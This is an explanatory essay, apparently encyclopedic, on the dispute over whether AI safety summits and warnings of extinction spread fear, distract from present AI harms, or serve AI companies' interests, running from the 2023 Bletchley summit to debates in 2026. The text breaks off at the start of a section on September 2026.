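# Do AI safety summits promote fear? The dispute over warnings of catastrophe and their effect on policy

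## The summits and the warning that drew the criticism

AI safety summits are intergovernmental meetings on the risks of artificial intelligence and how governments and companies should respond. The British government convened the first in November 2023. Other governments have since continued the series and dropped the word "safety" from its name. Attendees include heads of government, ministers, researchers, civil society groups and executives of the leading AI companies.

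Critics attacked the first summit before it opened. They argued that politicians who put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war frighten the public about a remote possibility, neglect the damage AI already does and end up with worse policy. Supporters answer that governments do not prepare for dangers unless someone names them. Much of the dispute concerns a few texts from 2023, which were often worded more cautiously than their headlines.

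Four summits have taken place so far. The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 (UK government, *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*). France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (French Foreign Ministry, *AI Action Summit*). India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, which *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) described as the first in the Global South. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

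The Bletchley summit was deliberately small. Officials planned for around 100 participants, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) counts about 150. The New Delhi summit drew hundreds of thousands, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a review by the think tank IAPS, lists more than 20 heads of state and delegates from over 100 countries.

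The complaint about fear continued after the summits were renamed. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy welcomed the move from talk of safety to talk of action and then of impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic. He said that too many international forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He cited a United Nations process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as his example, not the summit he was addressing.

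### The extinction statement of May 2023

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war entered the summits from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The statement contains no probability, date, explanation of how extinction would come about, or proposal for a law. Signatories endorsed a ranking of priorities, and could do so without a fixed view of how likely extinction is or how AI compares in destructiveness with a nuclear war.

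The first two signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who have won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, several professors at Chinese universities, the US congressman Ted Lieu, Bill Gates, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

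Scientists with no product to sell signed the same warning as executives who had one, and from the start some people read it as sincere and others as marketing. In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times also asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that experts, journalists and policymakers were already discussing a wide range of AI risks, but that people still found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. They wanted to open up that discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, so that each of them would know that the others worried too, and that the others knew it. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, they said they hoped to bring the subject "further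 into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can express in public without being thought cranks. The organisers did not list public alarm among their aims, though a statement that uses the word "extinction" may still alarm people.

The press release also covered risks other than extinction. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the world was already grappling with immediate risks such as malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment, and asked industry and governments to confront the threat from future systems as well. He pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and concluded that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

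### Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023

Five months later, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that a speech about AI's benefits would have been the easy one to give. He then warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, that terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction, and that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. Last, he described a "most unlikely but extreme" case in which humanity loses control of AI completely. There he quoted the statement word for word and credited it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts.

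He qualified this in the next lines, saying that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over the risk right now and that he did not "want to be alarmist". He added that there was a real debate, and that some experts "think it will never happen at all". He argued for acting anyway almost entirely because of how bad the outcome would be, rather than how likely it was. If such risks did materialise, he said, the consequences would be "incredibly serious", and many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He promised his audience "peace of mind" three times in the speech, and used the phrase again at Bletchley on 2 November, in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

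The measures Sunak announced were modest compared with the danger he had described. Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models, and would propose an international expert panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of AI science. It would not "rush to regulate", and Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This counts against the view that talk of extinction leads straight to heavy-handed law, since the politician who did most to spread the comparison also refused to legislate quickly. It fits better with some critics' suspicion that distant dangers give governments an excuse to delay rules for nearer ones.

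Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, published the comment *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023) the same day. He reported that the summit had already been criticised for a narrow guest list and "a doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Gill himself thought Sunak was right to attend to low-probability, high-impact risks, and gave Covid as an example. He also warned that Sunak's legacy would suffer if, in hindsight, he seemed simply to have over-reacted.

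### What the Bletchley summit covered, and what governments signed

Some weeks before, British officials had decided that the summit would cover frontier AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. *Frontier AI* (2023), the UK government discussion paper that accompanied Sunak's speech, explained that in October 2023 this mainly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The summit would also cover a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities.

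In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, officials singled out two kinds of possible harm from such models, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means using AI to help with a biological attack, a cyber-attack or interference with a critical system. Loss of control means danger from advanced systems that fail to follow human values and intentions. Officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to existing international processes and national governments, but wrote that this was "not to minimise the wider societal risks". Even so, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for a broader scope weeks before the delegates arrived.

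On the summit's first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint text. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It says the most significant capabilities of frontier models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it does not mention pandemics or nuclear war.

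One paragraph earlier, the declaration covers everyday risks, with a list that includes fairness, bias, privacy, human rights and deceptive content. The governments called all of these issues "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. For frontier AI, they called it "especially urgent" to understand the potential risks and the actions that might address them. A critic can fairly cite the declaration to show that frontier risks took priority at Bletchley, but it is poor evidence that 28 governments endorsed Sunak's comparison or ignored everyday risks.

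The discussions behind the declaration were calmer still. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank's commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes the official readout as describing current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and as presenting no existential risk. That judgement applied only to the models of 2023. According to the chair's summary, participants disagreed over which risks should come first, but noted that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms. Most of the civil society organisations in town that week were not invited, and Frank reports that they gathered at the British Library instead.

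### Terms that the two sides use

People on both sides use several terms loosely, and some of their disagreements dissolve once the terms are clear.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Sunak's last case, in which people lose control of AI for good, is an example. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or social breakdown short of extinction, such as terrorists starting an epidemic with a pathogen they made with AI's help. Someone can dismiss existential risk as fantasy and still take catastrophic risk seriously. The difference is easy to miss in speeches that move from bioweapons to superintelligence within a minute.

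Present harms, also called near-term or immediate harms, are those that AI already causes or is about to cause. Participants at Bletchley gave the example of systems that perpetuate discrimination because developers trained them on biased data. The boundary between present harms and catastrophic risks is not always clear. For example, criminals already use AI in cyber-attacks, and a similar attack on a national power grid could be catastrophic.

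Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, which can change how people judge it even when the facts stay the same. The organisers of the extinction statement headlined their press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the risk, but the signatories had endorsed only a claim about its priority. The Press Association's report of Sunak's speech, published by LBC as *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), similarly opens with the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war as though it were his own, and his remark about losing sleep comes in the ninth paragraph. Critics call framing "alarmist" when it makes a risk look more certain, closer or larger than the evidence warrants, a charge that is easier to make against both headlines than against the texts beneath them.

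Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to other issues. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure measures opinion, not salience, because a person can hold this belief and still rank AI far below prices or health care when asked what the government should deal with first.

### Four claims inside one charge

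People who object that the summits promote fear may mean that the warning is false, because the catastrophe will not happen or is much less likely than the speakers imply. Sunak conceded that some experts think it will not happen at all. Others may mean that the warning crowds out other concerns. According to CSIS, civil rights and labour advocates worried in 2023 that policymakers were abandoning their causes. A third objection, which lies behind the question in the Los Angeles Times, is that the warning serves somebody's interests, above all those of the companies whose chiefs signed it. Critics may also mean that the warning fails to motivate, because frightened people turn away or give up instead of pressing for action.

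Each of these claims can be true without the others. An accurate warning can crowd out other news, as a real hurricane pushes a factory closure off the front page. Companies can profit from a warning that is also correct. A firm that sells smoke alarms benefits from the fear of fire, even though fire is a real danger. Academics with nothing to gain can still be wrong about the future. The accuracy of a warning also doesn't determine whether it moves legislators or leaves readers numb.

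Critics do not all make the same claims, and some of the claims are hard to reconcile. Kratsios feared that the world would treat AI as it had treated nuclear power, a source of abundance that it "abandoned and left unrealized". That worry makes sense only if fear influences people, in a direction he thinks is mistaken. Critics who think talk of extinction fails to move the public object to the summits for a quite different reason.

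Each claim also requires different evidence. Judging whether the warning is true takes technical research and forecasts about systems that do not yet exist. Survey experiments can test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or fraud, and message tests can show whether it makes them more willing to act. Finding out who gains from the warning means examining lobbying and the laws that followed.

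## The argument that talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics argue that governments have limited time, money and expertise to devote to AI, so when warnings of extinction turn ministers' attention to people it might harm later, the people it already harms lose out. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis.

### The case in the critics' own words

The complaint is slightly older than the extinction statement. In May 2023, soon after Geoffrey Hinton began speaking publicly about the dangers of AI, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter (2023) replied in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*. They wrote that experts had warned of AI's present risks for years, and that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that the technology already affects.

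The journal Nature made the same argument in a June editorial headed *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", but that serious discussion of actual risks is. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), they reached this conclusion because they thought that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations to build AI, which weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editors' conclusion and replies that people can worry about two things at once.

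Machine-learning researchers including Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter also made this argument in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*. They called superintelligent AI an even more speculative idea than human-level AI, and pointed instead to the decision-making systems that employers and social media companies had adopted over the previous decade.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the sharpest version of this argument for a general audience in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published by Scientific American in August 2023. The existing dangers they list include wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software.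 They wrote that these dangers, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity", are the real threat. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

A good part of Hanna and Bender's argument depends on their view that language models understand nothing and cannot reason, so that a machine going rogue is a fantasy. The campaigners who wrote to Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, did not rely on that view. More than 100 organisations and experts signed their open letter, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations with tens of millions of members. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes it at length. The signatories called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote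 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". For millions of people, they wrote, the harms "are felt in the here and now", and they gave the examples of a worker fired by an algorithm and a borrower profiled by postcode.

On the same day, a rival "People's Summit for AI Safety" met in London. Its organiser, Clara Maguire, complained in The Citizens' *People's AI Summit Shares New Research* (2023) that the official summit "looks years into the future" and ignored the damage happening now.

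Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, was the most senior politician to take up the theme, in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the summit's opening day. The day before, Markey and Jacobs (2023), two members of the US Congress, had written to ask her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety". Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with AI-enabled cyber-attacks and bioweapons, the dangers that Sunak had stressed. She called them profound and said they demanded global action. She then turned to threats that "to many people, also feel existential". When a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father imprisoned because of biased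 facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

The New York Times headlined its report "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", according to a White House round-up of the coverage, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*. The speech was less of a rebuke than the headline suggests. Harris wanted more dangers to be considered, but she never claimed that talk of extinction draws attention away from the others. She also stretched "existential" to cover harms that can ruin one person's life as well as those that could end humanity. That makes a strong moral point, but it blurs a distinction governments need when they decide what to prepare for.

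### How a remote risk could displace documented harms

Together, the critics' writings describe a chain of cause and effect that starts with the Bletchley agenda. The agenda was restricted to frontier AI, and the time ministers spent discussing loss of control over future systems left them less time for welfare algorithms or facial recognition.

An agenda also determines whose knowledge is relevant. If the subject is what next year's largest model might do, many of the people who know most work for the companies building it, and a scholar of discrimination law has less to contribute. After the summit, Mittelstadt said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that researchers had spent a decade developing technical and policy remedies for the risks of existing systems. He complained that this work "is effectively being ignored" because the organisers had defined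 safety around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism.

Summit invitations tend to go to people with the relevant expertise, and few campaigners got into Bletchley. Those who did issued a joint statement on the first day, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), in which they called themselves "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone AI affects. On the second day Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, told the ministers and executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). She wanted governments to ask "safety for whom", and repeated Harris's examples from the day before.

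Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, a comment for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that organisations concerned with catastrophic risk already had ample funding, ties to leading companies and a story that journalists like to tell. He noted that technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the European Union. The European AI & Society Fund, a main source of money for civil society groups in the field, spent about €2 million a year. The figures show that the two sides have unequal resources, but not that talk of extinction caused this, since the larger sum covers technology lobbying in general.

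The American government set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. In March 2024 a coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, about what the institute should study. According to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), the signatories asked that emerging concerns not overshadow well-known harms that still needed "continued focus and investment".

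The final concern is that warnings of extinction crowd out lawmaking on present harms. Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and Mittelstadt answered that frontier AI should not become an excuse for leaving the "well-established harms of today's AI systems" unregulated. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, pointed out that public bodies in Britain were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias. Lulu Shi, another of the Oxford academics, called the emphasis on human extinction dangerous because it drew attention away from surveillance that punishes people in marginalised groups.

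The argument is plausible, but some of its steps are better supported than others. Nobody disputes that civil society had few seats at Bletchley. It is less clear that the summit's subject was the cause, because such a small meeting would have excluded most campaigners whatever it was about. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford who described himself as no "doomer", also argued that the alternative to Bletchley "was not a better event" but nothing at all. If he is right, the summit did not displace a discussion of present harms.

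The two sides even disagree about which subject was neglected. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, defended the agenda by saying that no one had yet done in-depth international work "solely on the Frontier", but Marsh thought frontier risks already had plenty of advocates. At least some new money for present harms was announced in the week when extinction was most in the news. Harris said in the same London speech that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to work on AI in the public interest, including protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

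### The visibility gap

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, most of whom work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* in 2024. The paper describes a "visibility gap between real-world consequences and speculative risks". Researchers have documented a wide range of harms from foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build products such as ChatGPT. Yet the most prominent international initiatives, including the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, prioritized catastrophic risks and a narrow technical idea of safety.

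The team reviewed the literature to make the neglected harms visible. They started with a core set of papers they already knew, then traced the works these papers cited and the works that cited them, which yielded 64 articles. A structured search of five databases yielded 114, including 11 duplicates, which brought the total to 167. The team coded each paper for the risks and harms it covered and sorted the results into 14 categories at three levels of impact: on individuals, on society and on the natural environment. Bias and discrimination appeared especially often. Fewer papers dealt mainly with people's overdependence on AI or with the opacity of the systems.

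The review establishes that the evidence on present harms is broad. It acknowledges that it covers only academic work in English, almost all of it from before August 2023, and that many of the papers had not been peer reviewed. A larger limit for testing the distraction hypothesis is that the review counted what researchers had studied, but not what ministers discussed, what officials read or how either changed after the extinction statement. Its claim that the narrower focus "tended to draw attention away" from pressing problems therefore rests on a reading of the policy debate, which it supports by citing other critics.

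### The objection from the global South

A related complaint is about whose dangers get attention. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues trace the emphasis on catastrophe to rich countries, English-language media and the places where companies develop the largest models. The campaigners inside the Bletchley summit likewise asked for more voices "from regions outside of the Global North".

Marsh gave two examples of what such voices might have raised. Workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling toxic and sometimes traumatising text for ChatGPT. In Quilicura, Chile, a Google data centre threatened to worsen drought. Neither harm depends on what future models can do or calls for new science. Marsh argued that such problems require governments to observe existing human rights.

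Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) take the objection further in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, arguing that what people regard as the "worst case" for AI depends on their culture, including what they understand by intelligence. One candidate is a rogue superintelligence, but they offer a less dystopian one, in which a few rich countries and their companies write the rules for everyone else. People in poorer countries would then live under laws and systems that others designed, which Gwagwa and Mollema call cultural imposition. Those people would also suffer what the philosopher Miranda Fricker named hermeneutical injustice, in which part of a group's experience is not widely understood because the group has no share in shaping the concepts. A Kenyan data labeller whose injury fits no category of "AI risk" would be an example.

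This argument is stronger as a criticism of who sets the agenda than as a criticism of talk about extinction. A summit devoted entirely to algorithmic bias could also have reflected only European and American experience. Gwagwa and Mollema themselves cite Bletchley as one sign of a worldwide wish for common ethical standards. Kenya and Chile signed the Bletchley Declaration, though a government's signature does not give its data labellers or drought-stricken residents a part in the discussions. Poorer countries also have concerns other than present harms. Xiaolan Fu, who studies technology and development at Oxford, worried that Africa would again miss the benefits, and welcomed an £80 million programme to use AI for development in the world's poorest countries.

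### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that the distraction hypothesis appeared constantly in newspapers, blogs and interviews but hardly ever in academic journals, so they reconstructed it as a formal argument and tried to refute it. Most of them are philosophers. The team has some connection to the dispute, because one member, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

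In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they advocate self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to aim legislative proposals at future AI.

A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. If all the premises are true, the conclusion follows. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

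They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the rise, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. Whatever the cause, more money could pay for work on both present and future problems. Their argument about the cause is persuasive, because ChatGPT came out six months before the extinction statement.

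They reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement as well as executives, and that business leaders are prominent because of wealth and power they already had. Tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the dangers. This reply does not fully answer the complaint from Bletchley, because the campaigners were objecting to who attended the summit, not to who signed the statement.

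Both sides have little evidence about how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues cite Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. But an apology after a public embarrassment is weak evidence of what a company tells ministers in private. Swoboda and colleagues also cite OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. They suggest that a company that wanted to publicise future dangers as a diversion would be unlikely to silence people who warned of them. They concede that some distraction could result if companies spoke only of systems that do not yet exist and explicitly played down current harms.

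Their best evidence is what politicians have done. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In California, where legislators considered both present harms and catastrophic risks, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. He vetoed the one bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller systems that might do as much damage. These cases are American, however, and critics in Britain were complaining about a government that had declined to legislate on either present harms or catastrophic risks.

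Swoboda and colleagues grant that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, but they think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. Critics can reply that global warming is already measurable, whereas the dispute over extinction from AI is partly about whether the danger exists.

The remaining premise, which connects the four effects to distraction, is that attention and resources are zero-sum, so one cause can gain only what another loses. Swoboda and colleagues deny that this is always true. They cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field were still receiving funds. These trends rule out a collapse of interest in present harms, but interest might still have grown faster without the talk of extinction.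 Testing that would require comparing places or periods that differed in little besides how much people talked about extinction.

Each of the four effects rests on two empirical claims, that something happened and that talk of extinction caused it. Guest lists, lobbying records, budgets and legislative calendars could settle much of this. The connecting premise is also empirical, and whether it holds probably varies with the resource. Seats at a two-day summit are fixed, but a government can enlarge an AI budget, although rarely as fast as the demands on it grow. Public concern may not be fixed at all. In survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not reduce readers' worry about immediate harms.

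Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction may occur. They reconstructed the argument themselves and attribute it to no one in particular, so their conclusion does not fit every critic's version as well. For example, a campaigner could drop the claim about investment and still object to an agenda that left no time for workers.

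### Rules that serve both concerns

Another reply is that progress on one concern often helps the other. Brauner and Chan, both doctoral researchers working on AI safety at the time, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023) that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

Many critics agree. The letter to Sunak said that tackling today's harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". The campaigners at Bletchley said the foundations should be independent testing of AI systems at every stage of development and use, legal liability when things go wrong, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions. The signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks.

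Such rules could address both present harms and catastrophic risks. An inspector with a legal right to examine a model can test whether it ranks job applicants by race and whether it helps users make a pathogen. A company that must pay for the damage its products do has a reason to prevent both wrongful refusals of benefits and cyber-attacks. Harris promised that the American government would collect reports of AI errors in hospitals, which would give officials practice in spotting failures before they spread.

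The overlap has limits, and much depends on how governments write the rules. Kak welcomed the companies' promise at Bletchley to let outsiders test new models before release, but noted that it was voluntary and asked what would happen to systems already in use. Marsh thought the same testing could strengthen the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, because some companies might otherwise assess themselves. He added that testers who looked only for frontier dangers would miss the treatment of workers, the collection of data and harm to the environment. A rule that applies only to the largest models would also not cover a small facial recognition system that leads police to arrest someone.

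Some measures against present harms do little against extreme ones. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing bias from training data, which might do little to prevent loss of control. Liability applies after harm has occurred, so it offers no remedy if a catastrophe leaves no one to sue. Governments that want to address both kinds of danger can use many of the same measures for each, but will still have to fund some separately.

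### The complaint in 2025 and 2026

Bender and Hanna (2025) published their criticism as a book, *The AI Con: How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*. Early in 2026 Bender told National Geographic that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) from the Tech Policy Lab, a research centre at her university. She again said that immediate risks concerned her more than harm to humanity as a whole.

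In May 2026 Bender spoke to the BBC for an article titled "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". The Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies tell people to "look over here", and never mind "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". She was criticising the companies' marketing, whereas critics in 2023 had mostly blamed governments for choosing the wrong agenda. Her remarks restate the claim without new measurements of where officials or the public direct their attention.

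Other critics have dropped the distraction argument, including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments in 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong to make it. He no longer believed that talk of extinction crowded out present harms, either in individual opinion or among the coalitions that lobby on AI policy. He thought these coalitions had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

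## The argument that alarm serves AI companies and leads to bad rules

A critic can give up the distraction argument, as Arvind Narayanan did, and still ask who gains when people fear AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023 while their companies were selling the technology it warned about. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, and their leaders were calling for the whole industry to slow down.

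Critics who distrust such warnings often merge four claims:

- The advertising claim: talk of danger sells the product, because a machine that could end civilisation must be very capable.
- The deflection claim: talk of danger steers governments towards future systems and self-regulation, so that companies escape rules on what they sell now.
- The barrier claim: talk of danger produces rules that only large firms can meet, which hurts start-ups and the developers of open models, which anyone can download and run.
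- The over-regulation claim: talk of danger produces too many rules, and society loses the benefits of AI.

The over-regulation claim requires no bad faith from anyone, and AI companies would be among the losers if it were true.

### The claims at the time of Bletchley

An early version of the deflection claim came from Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, she told Reuters that its letter promoted priorities and a story about AI that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring harms already under way was a privilege some people did not have. Elon Musk, who had funded the institute and signed the letter, founded his own AI company that year. Mitchell's remark explains how a warning about the future can serve its backers, but it does not show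 that any firm avoided a rule.

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng. They accepted that people can misuse open models but said the same of closed ones, and they rejected the idea that only tight corporate control can protect society. They warned that governments that rush into the wrong rules can concentrate power and weaken competition. This is a mild form of the barrier claim, since the signatories did not allege that anyone wanted bad rules. At least one signatory had an interest in the outcome, because LeCun's employer released open models.

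Mozilla had also signed the campaigners' letter to Rishi Sunak, published a day earlier. Within two days it had complained that the summit neglected present harms and that hasty rules for frontier models could entrench the largest firms. The two complaints are consistent, since a government could make both mistakes at once.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US* that governments that took existential risk seriously would hold back useful AI. He asked why policymakers who believed this would fund advances that might bring catastrophe closer. World leaders had held no summit at the same level on how AI could improve health, education or sustainability, and he thought this showed that politicians find it easier to imagine machines destroying humanity than feeding the poor. He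 believed the United States had the most to lose, because most countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration had no frontier AI companies that future rules could restrain.

Castro wanted other countries to adopt American safety standards, including common definitions and guidelines for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. He complained that talk of extinction had wasted a chance to agree on such standards.

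Castro overstates what the governments signed, since the declaration does not call AI an existential risk. The speeches support his argument better. In her opening remarks, Michelle Donelan compared AI to the discovery of the ozone hole and spoke of tackling "an existential problem". Kamala Harris warned of threats to humanity's existence, and Castro noted that she left out Sunak's caveat that some experts disagree.

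### Too little regulation or too much

If the deflection claim is right, we should see companies warning loudly about the future while they offer voluntary promises and resist binding duties, and governments leaving today's products alone. If the barrier claim is right, we should see large companies lobbying for licences, audits and approvals, and small ones fighting them. If Castro's over-regulation claim is right, we should see strict rules or weak public support for AI, whatever the companies want. Evidence for the deflection claim will therefore often count against the other two.

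In the United States, for example, Stanton (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that federal AI legislation had largely stalled three years after Bletchley. This is hard to reconcile with the over-regulation claim, at least in the country Castro worried about most. Congress has also not yet created the barrier that other critics fear, though they can reply that they were warning about the future.

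People who think warnings of catastrophe distract from today's AI would expect weak law, but weak law supports their view only if the warnings caused it. According to Stanton, Republicans in Congress took their cue from President Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation. Trump rejected the warnings as well as the rules, so fear of future AI does not explain his neglect of today's AI.

AI companies have asked for both weaker and stronger rules. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. That fits the deflection claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in November 2026 for binding federal law with mandatory audits, which a company trying to escape rules should oppose. His request fits the barrier claim, but a sincerely worried executive might also make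 it.

A company could pursue both aims through a single federal law that was too weak to trouble large firms, costly enough to burden small ones, and able to override stricter state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Amodei does not appear to be asking for such a law. In the blog commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, who considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, writes that Amodei presents his proposals as a minimum and opposes broad preemption.

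The claim that alarm works as advertising for AI companies has no implications for law. Evidence for the claim has to come from customers and investors, and Anthropic's sale of shares in 2026 provided some.

### The warnings of September 2026

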